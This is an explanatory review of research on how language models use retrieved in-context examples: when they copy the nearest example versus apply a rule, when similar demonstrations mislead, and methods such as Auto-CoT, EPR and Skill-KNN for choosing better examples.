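Most tests can't distinguish copying from applying a rule, because both lead to the same answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a prompt with twelve lines of invented words. Lines whose words end in "-om" have the answer "quil", and lines whose words end in "-ak" have the answer "zorp". The correct answer for a query ending in "-om" is "quil", which a model could produce either by working out the rule or by repeating the answer from the most similar lines.

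Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the two give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. Here is one in the same form, with new words:

```
small tib = tib-ka
big lorn = lorn-esh
one mep = mep-ri
many duv = duv-dor
small one kass = kass-ka-ri
small many pell = pell-ka-dor
big one nush = nush-esh-ri
big many fim =
```

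The ending for "big" is "-esh" and the ending for "many" is "-dor", so the correct answer is "fim-esh-dor". No line combines these two endings. The closest line is "big one nush", and a model that copied the endings from that line would answer "fim-esh-ri". The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 open models with between 0.4 and 13 billion weights. Let p(copy) and p(correct) be those probabilities. The measure is

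P(copy) = p(copy) / (p(copy) + p(correct))

Six models scored at least 0.70 and so favoured the copied answer. Eight scored 0.30 or less and favoured the correct one. The other three fell between. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights (billions) | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first of four (%) | Correct form written with no options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
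| Pythia | 12 | 0.80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 | 0.58 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 34 | 6 |
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 0.21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.00 | 100 | 93 |

Pythia with 12 billion weights copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion did not, so size is not the main difference. But five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, so the split may reflect how one older family learned from its data more than a general division among models. The last column is a harder test than the ranking because a model can recognise the right form among four options without being able to produce it. Even the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 wrote the right form only 30% of the time.

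To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to chosen words when it produced its answer, but left the prompt unchanged. In Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, the copied answer was about 8 times as probable as the correct one. Blocking attention to the final ending of the closest line made the correct answer about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, the correct answer was initially about 7,000 times as probable as the copied one. Blocking attention to the word "many" in the query made the copied answer about 4 times as probable as the correct one. Blocking attention to unrelated lines made little difference. The copying models' answers therefore depended on the closest example, while the other models' answers depended on the query.

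Deleting the closest line is more like what a retrieval system could do. This made the correct answer the more probable one in two Pythia models and the smallest Qwen3, but slightly reduced the margin in Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. On this task, the nearest example hurts models that copy but has little effect on models that combine definitions. Because the task is designed to make copying wrong, it shows how a model behaves when the two strategies conflict, but does not show how often they conflict in ordinary use.

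### When the change happens in training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which allowed Yang and colleagues to follow the same test over time. They looked most closely at OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights. Early on, the ending of the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested value ("many" in the example above) did. This reversed somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training text. Accuracy at choosing among four options rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of questions. The model did not write the correct form by itself in at least 15% of cases until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

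A model can be wrong because it follows the nearest example, or because it follows the query but can't yet build the answer. In OLMo-2, accuracy was no better than chance at either stage.

The same order of events appeared in several other models, but not in every case. Seven of 17 training runs ended above chance, and in each of these the requested value's influence first overtook the nearest example's before accuracy rose or at about the same time. In one older OLMo run, the two influences stayed almost equal for a long time while accuracy climbed. In a version of the task that used short codes instead of word endings, the shift in influence and the rise in accuracy happened at about the same time. In the ten runs that stayed below chance, the requested value's influence never overtook the nearest example's for good.

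Suppressing copying also does not seem to uncover a hidden ability to combine. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty that nearly eliminated its copying heads' attention to the nearest example's ending, it still never produced the correct form. They had more success when they replaced 3% of the training text of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, with invented documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. The skill did not carry over to other tests of combining rules, so this kind of training may fix one pattern of copying and leave others.

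### Does a model beat its neighbours' vote?

If a model only follows its examples, a program that counts their labels should do as well. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for text as a control. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues made it for models that read both images and text, and concluded that when examples are chosen by similarity, these models do no better than a majority vote over the examples in the prompt.

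That conclusion can't hold for every task. On OK-VQA, which has thousands of possible answers, IDEFICS scored about three times as high as the vote. Voting is much easier when a task has only two or three labels, particularly if the encoder places inputs with the same label close together. A majority vote is then competitive with the model and takes almost no compute.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model was voting either. If a model and a vote both get 80% of the questions right on a two-label task, they could give the same answer to every question or to only 60% of them. A better test is to check the model's answers on just the questions that the vote gets wrong. If the model gets nearly all of those wrong too, it is probably following its neighbours' labels, but if it gets many of them right, it is using something more than those labels. Yu and colleagues compared Prophet with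 its small model in this way.

Adding correctly labelled examples can push an image model's accuracy below chance. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, gave models a growing number of correctly labelled pictures. Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion weights, sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when it had no examples and 38% when it had 64. LLaVA-OneVision, with half a billion weights, fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from random guessing. The answers were still valid category names, so the models hadn't lost the format. Copying the label of an unrelated example, or taking a vote among random ones, would lower accuracy only to about 25%, and none of the four accounts explains a fall below that.

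Rostami traces the failure to the part of the network that joins pictures to text. Training a small add-on in the early and middle layers raised accuracy from 39% to 91% on a task with an invented rule and 16 examples, while an add-on of the same capacity in the late layers did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model of 2025, also lost accuracy as examples accumulated, so the problem is not confined to small models. Rostami also distinguishes keeping accuracy as examples accumulate from learning a new rule from them, two abilities that a single accuracy score combines. Some models did the first but not the second, and would look reliable in a test of familiar categories even though they had not learned the rule in the examples.

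### Reaching what the model already knows

A similar example can also help without supplying an answer or teaching a rule, by leading the model to use something it learned in training. In Liu and colleagues' Dewey decimal question, none of the retrieved examples mentioned Melvil Dewey, yet GPT-3 answered with his name when the examples were in the prompt. It must have learned the name in training, and the examples changed which learned fact it gave as the answer.

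Min and colleagues similarly suggest that demonstrations in general help a model recover links it has already learned from ordinary text, such as the link between a good review and the word "positive". Similar examples would strengthen this effect if they identified the task, or the kind of answer, more precisely. For example, a question about a town's county narrows down the task and answer more than a general geography question does.

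If this explanation is right, similar examples should help little when the model lacks the knowledge, unless they contain the answer. They should also help little when the model would have used the knowledge anyway. Wang and colleagues' results with LLaMA-7B are consistent with the first prediction, since the only large gain came on Natural Questions, where the pool contained paraphrases of test questions.

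Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, point out that ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU measure a model's ability to learn from a prompt together with its prior knowledge. A wrong answer may mean that the model couldn't use the examples, or only that it didn't know the subject. They instead use ICLEval, a benchmark of 2,040 items that replaces facts with strings of random characters, so the answer has to come from the prompt.

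In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 87% at looking up an entry in a dictionary given in the prompt, 97% at imitating a format, and only 7% at checking a format. Qwen3 with 4 billion weights scored 92%, 85% and 17% on the same tasks. These models can find and reproduce material in the prompt, but they don't always work out a rule from examples. Saglam and Kalogerias did not compare similar examples with random ones. Doing so on random strings would show whether similar examples help through their contents or by drawing on stored knowledge, because the model has no stored knowledge of random strings and any gain would have to come from the contents.

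## When do similar examples mislead?

A prompt built from the nearest examples can score lower than one built from random examples, as KATE's did on TriviaQA with the plain encoder. Later studies found the same on other tasks and traced it to several causes. The pool may contain wrong answers, the nearest example may answer a different question, correct examples may point the model to the wrong feature of the query, or fine-tuning may have taught the model to copy.

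### Wrong answers in the pool

Demonstrations for reasoning tasks usually need a worked solution as well as an answer, because in chain-of-thought prompting they show the model how to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Few people have thousands of worked solutions, so an easier option is to have the language model write them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tested whether choosing demonstrations by similarity still works when the model has written the solutions.

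The main test used MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. For each problem, eight others from the same set served as demonstrations, either the nearest by cosine similarity or a random eight. GPT-3 wrote their solutions after the cue "Let's think step by step", and nobody checked them. Two further tests used datasets with solutions written by people: GSM8K (school maths problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra, with four demonstrations).

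| Demonstrations | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) | AQuA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the cue | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
| Random questions | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Nearest questions | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |
| Fixed set written by hand | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |
| Who wrote the solutions to the random and nearest questions | GPT-3 | People | People |

On MultiArith, choosing the nearest questions as examples did worse than choosing random ones by 3.4 points, or about 20 problems. With human-written solutions, the nearest questions did slightly better. Their lead on AQuA is only nine questions out of 254, which is stronger evidence that retrieval did no harm there than that it helped. The two results also come from different datasets, so comparing them can't prove that GPT-3's mistakes caused the loss on MultiArith.

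The MultiArith errors make that explanation much more likely. With only the cue, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 problems wrong. It failed again on 60 of those 128 (46.9%) when given the nearest questions as demonstrations, and on 33 (25.8%) when given random ones. Subtracting these from the total errors leaves about 43 errors with the nearest questions and 50 with random ones on the 472 problems that GPT-3 could already solve. Similar examples therefore did harm only on the kinds of problem that GPT-3 got wrong with the cue alone, and were no worse, perhaps a little better, on the kinds it handled well.

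Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". In one case, all the problems were about a chef who has cooked some potatoes and needs to know how long the rest will take:

| | Potatoes | Already cooked | Minutes each | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest demonstration | 9 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| Another near demonstration | 13 | 5 | 6 | 78 | 48 |
| Query | 15 | 8 | 9 | 135 | 63 |

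GPT-3 had misread "the rest" as the total in the similar demonstrations, and with those in the prompt it made the same mistake on the query. With random demonstrations it answered 63, even though one of them, about the price of a restaurant meal, was also wrong.

To see whether mistakes gather in this way across the dataset, they sorted the 600 problems into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a chosen number of central points. GPT-3's error rate was 21.3% overall but 52.3% in the worst cluster. On average, 1.7 of eight random demonstrations would be wrong, compared with 4.2 of eight from the worst cluster.

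Their remedy, Auto-CoT, spreads the demonstrations across the clusters:

1. Encode all the questions and sort them into as many clusters as the prompt will have demonstrations.
2. In each cluster, start with the question closest to the centre and let GPT-3 write a solution.
3. Keep the question if it has at most 60 tokens and the solution has at most five steps. For most arithmetic sets, also check that the final answer appears in the reasoning. Otherwise, try the next closest question.
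4. Put the chosen questions and solutions, one from each cluster, into a single prompt for the whole dataset.

If the mistakes are concentrated in one cluster, at most one demonstration in eight should be wrong. With GPT-3, Auto-CoT scored 92.0% on MultiArith and matched or beat hand-written demonstrations on all ten datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried, though by a point or less on eight of them. With Codex, Auto-CoT beat the hand-written demonstrations on two datasets but scored 3.6 points lower on MultiArith.

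Variety probably explains only part of this success. Without the checks in step 3, the MultiArith prompts contained 1.3 wrong solutions on average, not far below the 1.7 expected from random draws. With the checks, they contained 0.3. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from preferring short questions with short solutions, which a similarity-based system could also do. There is separate evidence that variety helps, though. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately included wrong demonstrations, accuracy fell more if all the demonstrations came from the query's own cluster than if they came from different clusters. Auto-CoT's accuracy was largely unaffected even when half its demonstrations were wrong.

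Auto-CoT also doesn't choose examples separately for each query. With human-written solutions, retrieval scored 48.0% on GSM8K and 39.7% on AQuA, while Auto-CoT scored 47.9% and 36.5%, so clustering makes most sense when solutions are unreliable. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) reports that demonstrations chosen by clustering generally beat hand-written ones, but on GSM8K most of them were problems with three or four steps, and harder problems were missing. The clustered demonstrations did worse than the paper's own method, which uses labelled data, by 2.6%.

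Errors in worked solutions can do much more harm than random labels, which lowered accuracy by only a few points when Min and colleagues tested them on classification. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled one part of the hand-written MultiArith demonstrations between examples, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 73.8% for questions, 43.8% for reasoning and 17.0% for answers. If a solution is based on a misreading of the question, its reasoning and answer still match, which may be why Auto-CoT still worked with several such solutions.

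### The right answer to a different question

A correct demonstration can still supply the wrong answer, because it answers a different question. Questions about long documents are a good test of this, since their answers depend on the document.

*Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about letting LLaMA-2 read inputs longer than those it was trained on. An appendix compares using the training examples ranked highest by BM25, those ranked lowest, and random ones as demonstrations. BM25 scores examples by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The prompts had two demonstrations for Qasper (questions about research papers) and QuALITY (questions about long articles and stories), and one for QMSum (meeting summaries).

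| Model | Demonstrations | Qasper (F1) | QuALITY (exact match) | QMSum (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Closest | 27.3 | 33.9 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Random | 28.2 | 35.6 | 14.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Farthest | 28.4 | 35.9 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Closest | 28.5 | 46.2 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Random | 29.3 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Farthest | 29.0 | 47.5 | 15.5 |

On both question-answering sets, the closest examples gave the lowest scores with both models, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Random and farthest examples scored within 0.4 points of each other. These gaps are small, and An and colleagues report no repeated runs. The two models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be. The results are good evidence that choosing similar examples didn't help on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it hurt.

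The closest examples gave slightly better results on the summaries, but the choice of example had little chance to affect them. An and colleagues truncated prompts longer than 16,384 tokens from the left, and most QMSum inputs were longer than 16,000. A demonstration comes at the start of the prompt, so truncation would often have removed some or all of it.

An and colleagues suggest that the copying effect Lyu and colleagues had found with reviews explains the question-answering results, since an answer copied from a similar example is usually wrong for the new question. An and colleagues did not test this, but they could have done so by counting how many wrong answers matched an answer in the prompt.

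*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports how often a model's response answers one of the demonstrations instead of the query, and finds that one of the models had trouble telling the two apart. In settings where demonstrations were already doing harm, replacing random ones with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. Besides being more similar to the query, the retrieved examples were problems that the model sometimes failed, and their solutions were much longer, so the paper attributes the drop to prompt length as well as distraction. It proposes having a model first extract the useful knowledge from the demonstrations, so that the query is the only question left in the prompt.

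Two mathematics problems can be worded almost identically but need different methods. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a query about a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A perpendicular from the right angle divides the longest side into two pieces, and the task is to find the length of one. The retrieved question had a very similar embedding, but its solution broke the problem down differently. The model reused those steps and got the wrong answer. A less similar question with the same underlying structure as the query led it to the right method.

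*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports the same failure in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning. When a demonstration and the query share a lot of wording, these models often treat the two as the same problem and copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. In the paper's example, the demonstration arranges the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible, using two groups of digits that each add up to about 18. The query also mentions the digits 1 to 8 but asks about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the grouping and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

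That conclusion may be true. If the number uses each digit once, its digits add up to 36. For the number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. Since 36 is even, the difference must also be even, and it can't be more than 16, so it must be zero. The example is better evidence that the model copied a step without justifying it than that the step was wrong.

### Correct examples that point the wrong way

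The sentences "I can say this film is wonderful" and "I can't say this film is wonderful" are almost identical but have opposite labels. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies how correctly labelled examples like the second affect a model.

The researchers gave each model 32 film-review sentences from a version of SST-2 as demonstrations, with an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". They then replaced some of the demonstrations with sentences edited to change their sentiment, and changed the labels to match. Every demonstration was still correctly labelled, and the queries were unedited. They tested 15 models with 100 random draws for each proportion of edited demonstrations. As a control, they also replaced demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

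| Model | Zero-shot (%) | None edited (%) | Half edited (%) | Three quarters edited (%) | All edited (%) | All neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
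| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With every demonstration edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below their zero-shot accuracy, seven by more than five points. The neutral facts hurt accuracy far less, so the edited sentences were harmful, not just unhelpful. They seem to have taught the smaller models to associate words of praise with the label "negative".

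The harm depended on how many demonstrations were edited, though. When a quarter of them were, no model lost more than 1.5 points. The test is also small and easy. The zero-shot scores are all multiples of one in 110, which implies 110 test sentences, and most models got nearly all of them right. Averaging over 100 draws evens out differences due to which examples were drawn, but it doesn't tell us whether those 110 sentences are typical.

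Qiu and colleagues explain the result with a version of the latent-task account. They propose that a model infers the task from its demonstrations, along with what kind of input to expect and which features of the input matter, and that the last two can change even when the task stays the same. If so, edited demonstrations should help with edited queries, and for most models they did. On edited queries, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights scored 79.1% with no demonstrations, 37.3% with unedited demonstrations and 99.2% with edited ones. Unedited demonstrations, which are ordinary reviews, pushed 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot scores on those queries.

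The two smallest models don't fit the explanation. On edited queries, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion weights scored 58.2% without demonstrations and 15.8% with edited demonstrations, and the smallest Gemma 4 fell from 52.7% to 28.8%. Both scored far below chance with demonstrations that matched the queries, a fall like the one Rostami found with pictures.

These experiments drew their demonstrations at random, so they don't show how often a similarity search would return such examples. But Qiu and colleagues also found that the original and edited sentences were very alike. Their RoBERTa vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and they shared 87% of their words and punctuation marks. When BM25 ranked the pool for each query, 93% of the top eight examples were the same whether the pool held the originals or the edited versions. The edits that change the label therefore have almost no effect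 on which examples BM25 selects. The cosine figure is harder to interpret, because vectors from an untuned RoBERTa tend to be close together even for unrelated sentences, and Qiu and colleagues give no figure for unrelated sentences.

Close resemblance also seems to have made the harm worse. When the edited sentences were longer and less like the originals, accuracy fell less at low proportions of edited examples. The effect of the edited examples' position varied by model. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, LLaMA-2 7B scored 72.9% when their positions were random and 58.1% when they were next to the query, while LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 88.5% and 92.8%, respectively.

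Qiu and colleagues ran similar tests on logic and arithmetic. For the logic problems, they added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and reordered the premises, without changing the reasoning or the answer. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5 14B scored 67.6% with eight altered demonstrations, down from 74.5% with clean ones but still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%. Only three of the 12 models scored below zero-shot on that set, and none did on the easier ones. Two of the three, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B, were already below zero-shot with clean demonstrations. The third, LLaMA-3.1 8B, dropped from 57.8% to 51.9%, below its zero-shot score of 53.0%.

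For the arithmetic problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. They used only LLaMA-2 models, with 16 demonstrations. On the more complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13-billion and 70-billion models didn't get worse. On the simple problems, the 7-billion and 70-billion models each lost six to ten points, and the 13-billion model lost nothing.

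They tested no remedy, but they recommend choosing demonstrations that are useful as well as correct. They call a demonstration useful if removing it raises the error rate on the intended queries. Usefulness depends on the model, the queries and the other demonstrations in the prompt, so checking the label can't establish it.

### Fine-tuning that teaches copying

Whether a model makes good use of a similar example can also depend on its training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a task tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Including solved examples in the training inputs can prevent this by teaching the model to use them. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of those examples strongly affects what the model learns.

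They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to translate from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, using 50,000 sentence pairs per language. Each training input had up to five solved examples, chosen either at random or by similarity to the sentence being translated. The test prompts had five. Malu and colleagues then grouped the test cases into thirds of the similarity scale, according to how close the best example in the prompt was to the query:

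| Examples during fine-tuning | No close example in the test prompt | Very close example in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accurate | Hardly any better, and worse than after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Nearest | Worse than after any other kind of fine-tuning | Much better |
| Mixed | About as accurate as the best | Among the best, and ahead of training on the nearest |

The pattern was similar when the models turned questions into database queries or requests into a formal language, except that in the database task, training on the nearest examples did not hurt performance on questions without a close example. Malu and colleagues think this was because the pool was small, so even the nearest examples were often not very similar.

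To find out why, they tracked three things during training. They estimated how much a model relied on its weights by comparing its output when given random examples to its output when given none. They measured its use of context by adding a paraphrase of the query, with the correct answer, to the prompt and checking whether the output followed the examples most like the query. To measure copying, they scrambled the prompt so that no answer belonged to its input, and checked whether the output still reproduced one of the answers not attached to the paraphrase. Training on random examples steadily reduced the use of context. Training on the nearest examples preserved it, but taught the model less of the task and left it more prone to copying.

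Models trained on the nearest examples sometimes copied an example's translation even when the prompt was unscrambled. One was asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions seen in clinical trials into Lithuanian. It gave the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", word for word from an example. Another was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into Tamil, and instead repeated the translation of a sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The only content word the two sentences share is "Iraq". The model trained on the mixture translated the new sentence, although it credited the report to Iraqi journalists.

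In the mixture, half of the training prompts have random examples, a quarter have the nearest ones, and a quarter have one example that is likely to be similar and the rest random. In a tenth of the random and nearest prompts, a paraphrase of the target sentence, with its correct translation, replaces one example. Copying never helps when all the examples are random and helps too often when all are the nearest. In the mixture it helps in some prompts and fails in others, so the model has to check how closely an example matches before relying on it.

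Much of the full method's benefit seems to come from the paraphrases. Removing them lowered accuracy on queries that had a very close example, while removing the real similar examples lowered it on queries with a moderately close one. A simple mixture of prompts with random examples and prompts with nearest examples did as well as the full method except at high similarity, and the two performed equally well once Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from the full method. The results therefore show no benefit from mixing similar and random examples within one prompt, although the paper recommends it. Paraphrases can also be overused. When every training sentence had a paraphrase in the pool and the model always saw the nearest examples, accuracy dropped sharply on queries without a close match.

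In translation tests by Malu and colleagues, even ordinary fine-tuning without in-context examples left a model worse than its untuned version when the prompt included a very similar example. This matters even to someone who only writes prompts, because a fine-tuned model may use retrieved examples much less well than the model it came from. The tests did not cover classification or reasoning tasks, or prompts with more than five examples.

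### What to check before relying on similarity

Some of these failures are predictable from the pool itself, before any prompt goes to a language model.

Label quality is the first thing to check, especially if a model wrote the answers. Mistakes can be concentrated in one cluster, as GPT-3's were on MultiArith, so an average error rate isn't enough. A user can sort the pool into clusters and have a person check about 30 examples from each, which takes 240 checks for eight clusters. A cluster with a 52% error rate would show about 16 mistakes in 30. The user can then correct or remove the examples in a bad cluster, or use a fixed set of verified examples for queries that fall into it.

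The user can also check whether the encoder captures the distinctions between labels by finding each pool example's nearest neighbour and recording how often the two share a label. In a pool with four equally common classes, two random examples agree 25% of the time, so a rate close to that means the encoder's similarity scores have little to do with the labels. Breaking the results down by class shows which classes the encoder confuses. Likely cases are negated reviews and customer requests with nearly synonymous labels (see the next section). If the answers are free text, a person can read 20 or 30 pairs of neighbours and judge whether the same method solves both examples in each pair.

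When nearly all the examples share a label, a model may simply repeat it. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2023) found that the nearest neighbours of a test item mostly belonged to its own class. To discourage copying, *PromptAid*, their tool for helping non-experts write prompts, picks one example from that class and the rest from other classes. This requires knowing the test item's true class, so it can't work on new queries. It could also give the answer away, because on a two-class task with five examples, the correct label is always the one that appears only once. A user who doesn't know the answer can instead take the nearest examples from every class, as Pantelidis and colleagues did in one of their comparisons.

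Near-duplicates are easy to find by listing the pairs of pool examples with the highest similarity, but how to handle them depends on their answers. If two examples have the same input and the same answer, one is redundant. Several copies can fill a prompt, and Kossen and colleagues found that repeating an example several times made a model more likely to copy it. If the inputs mean the same but the answers differ, at least one label is probably wrong. In the potato problems, the wording is almost the same but the correct answers differ. A copied answer will then nearly always be wrong, and a mistake in one solution is likely to recur in its neighbours, so a varied set of checked examples is safer than the nearest ones.

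Overlap between the pool and the test queries, which probably raised KATE's score on Natural Questions, can hide all these problems. Malu and colleagues reported accuracy separately for queries with a very close neighbour, a moderately close neighbour and no close neighbour. A user can expose the problems by doing the same and adding a random baseline for each group. If retrieval beats random examples only in the closest group, the system can retrieve examples for those queries and use a fixed set for the others.

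## Can selection do better than raw similarity?

Many failures of similarity search came from examples that read like the query but needed a different answer. Researchers have tried to improve the search in three ways. They have trained the encoder on examples that helped a language model, rewritten the questions so the search compares methods instead of wording, and chosen the examples as a group so they don't all show the same thing.

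Papers on these methods often emphasise the gain over random examples. For a system that already retrieves neighbours, the useful comparison is with plain nearest neighbours, found either by a ready-made encoder or by BM25, which scores examples by shared words.

### Training the encoder on what helps

In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) used a language model to determine which examples are good. They tested this method, efficient prompt retrieval (EPR), on semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal expression that a program can execute. For instance, "call Zoey's wife" becomes a nested command that looks up a contact by relationship and then places the call.

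EPR builds its training data from the pool itself:

1. Take a solved example with input x and output y. Use BM25 to find the 50 other examples whose outputs are most like y. The search can use y because this is training, where the answers are known.
2. Put each candidate e alone in a prompt, followed by x, and have a language model compute the probability of the correct output, P(y | e, x).
3. Label the five candidates with the highest probabilities as positives and the five with the lowest as negatives.
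4. Train two small encoders, one for inputs (E) and one for complete examples (F), so that x lies close to its positives and far from its negatives.

Similarity is the dot product sim(x, e) = E(x) · F(e). The last step minimises a contrastive loss, which is low when the positive example scores well above the negatives:

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻))) ]

Here e⁺ is one positive, and the sum runs over the negatives. If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the fraction is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the positive's score to 3 cuts the loss to 0.17. With B training examples in a batch, each example has 2B − 1 negatives: one of its own, plus a positive and a negative from each of the others. Its own negative is hard to tell apart from the positives because BM25 picked it for its resemblance to the correct output.

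Once trained, EPR is about as fast as KATE, but its stored vectors also reflect each example's answer.

The first tests used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, both to score the candidates and to answer the queries. The task in the BREAK dataset is to split a question into steps, and MTOP and SMCalFlow consist of requests to a digital assistant.

| Selection method | BREAK (%) | MTOP (%) | SMCalFlow (%) |
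|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest, ready-made sentence encoder | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest, BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Encoder trained on BM25 scores | 23.6 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| BM25, searching with the correct output | 32.3 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Language model scoring with the correct output | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

EPR beat the ready-made encoder by 10 to 16 points and BM25 by 6 to 11. The fourth row uses the same training procedure with BM25 scores in place of the language model's probabilities. It did worse than BM25 itself, so EPR's gain came from using those probabilities rather than from training alone. On two of the three tasks, EPR also beat a search that could compare examples with the correct output, so an example's usefulness depends on more than the output similarity that answer-aware selection aims for. The last row applies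 EPR's scoring directly to the test questions. This can't be done in practice, but the result suggests that a better encoder could gain a lot more.

One BREAK question asked for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. EPR retrieved "What is the code of the city with the most students?", which also requires counting something for each item, finding the extreme and returning its code. Another trained retriever found "What destination has the fewest number of flights?", which is also about flights but doesn't ask for a code. GPT-Neo answered correctly only with EPR's examples.

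Much of the benefit seems to come from examples whose output structure the model can reuse. On MTOP, GPT-Neo's output had the same structure as an example output in its prompt 84.5% of the time. Accuracy was 71.6% on those questions and 23.4% on the rest. Questions without a matching example are probably harder anyway, so the gap overstates the effect, but copying a structure is still a good strategy on these tasks.

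Wang and colleagues, who traced LLaMA-7B's gain on Natural Questions to paraphrases, extended the approach to 30 tasks. They trained a reward model to rate examples using the language model's feedback, then trained a faster encoder to imitate the ratings. They report gains on tasks not used in training and attribute the improvement to retrieving examples with similar patterns.

### Describing the skill instead of the question

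Skill-KNN changes the encoder's input without changing the encoder. An, Zhou and colleagues developed it in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), mainly for translating English questions into SQL database queries. They wrote descriptions of the skills needed for 16 questions. For "Show all majors", the skill is selecting distinct values in a column. GPT-3.5 then used these descriptions as examples to describe every other question in the pool and each new query. An ordinary encoder embeds the descriptions, and the search proceeds as usual.

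On Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, the training and test questions concern different databases. Finding a question about the same kind of thing is therefore little help, and plain neighbours did no better than random examples overall. These are the results with four examples per prompt and the same encoder in both nearest-neighbour columns:

| Model | Random (%) | Nearest questions (%) | Nearest skill descriptions (%) |
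|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-002 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | 74.2 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.3 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 81.3 |

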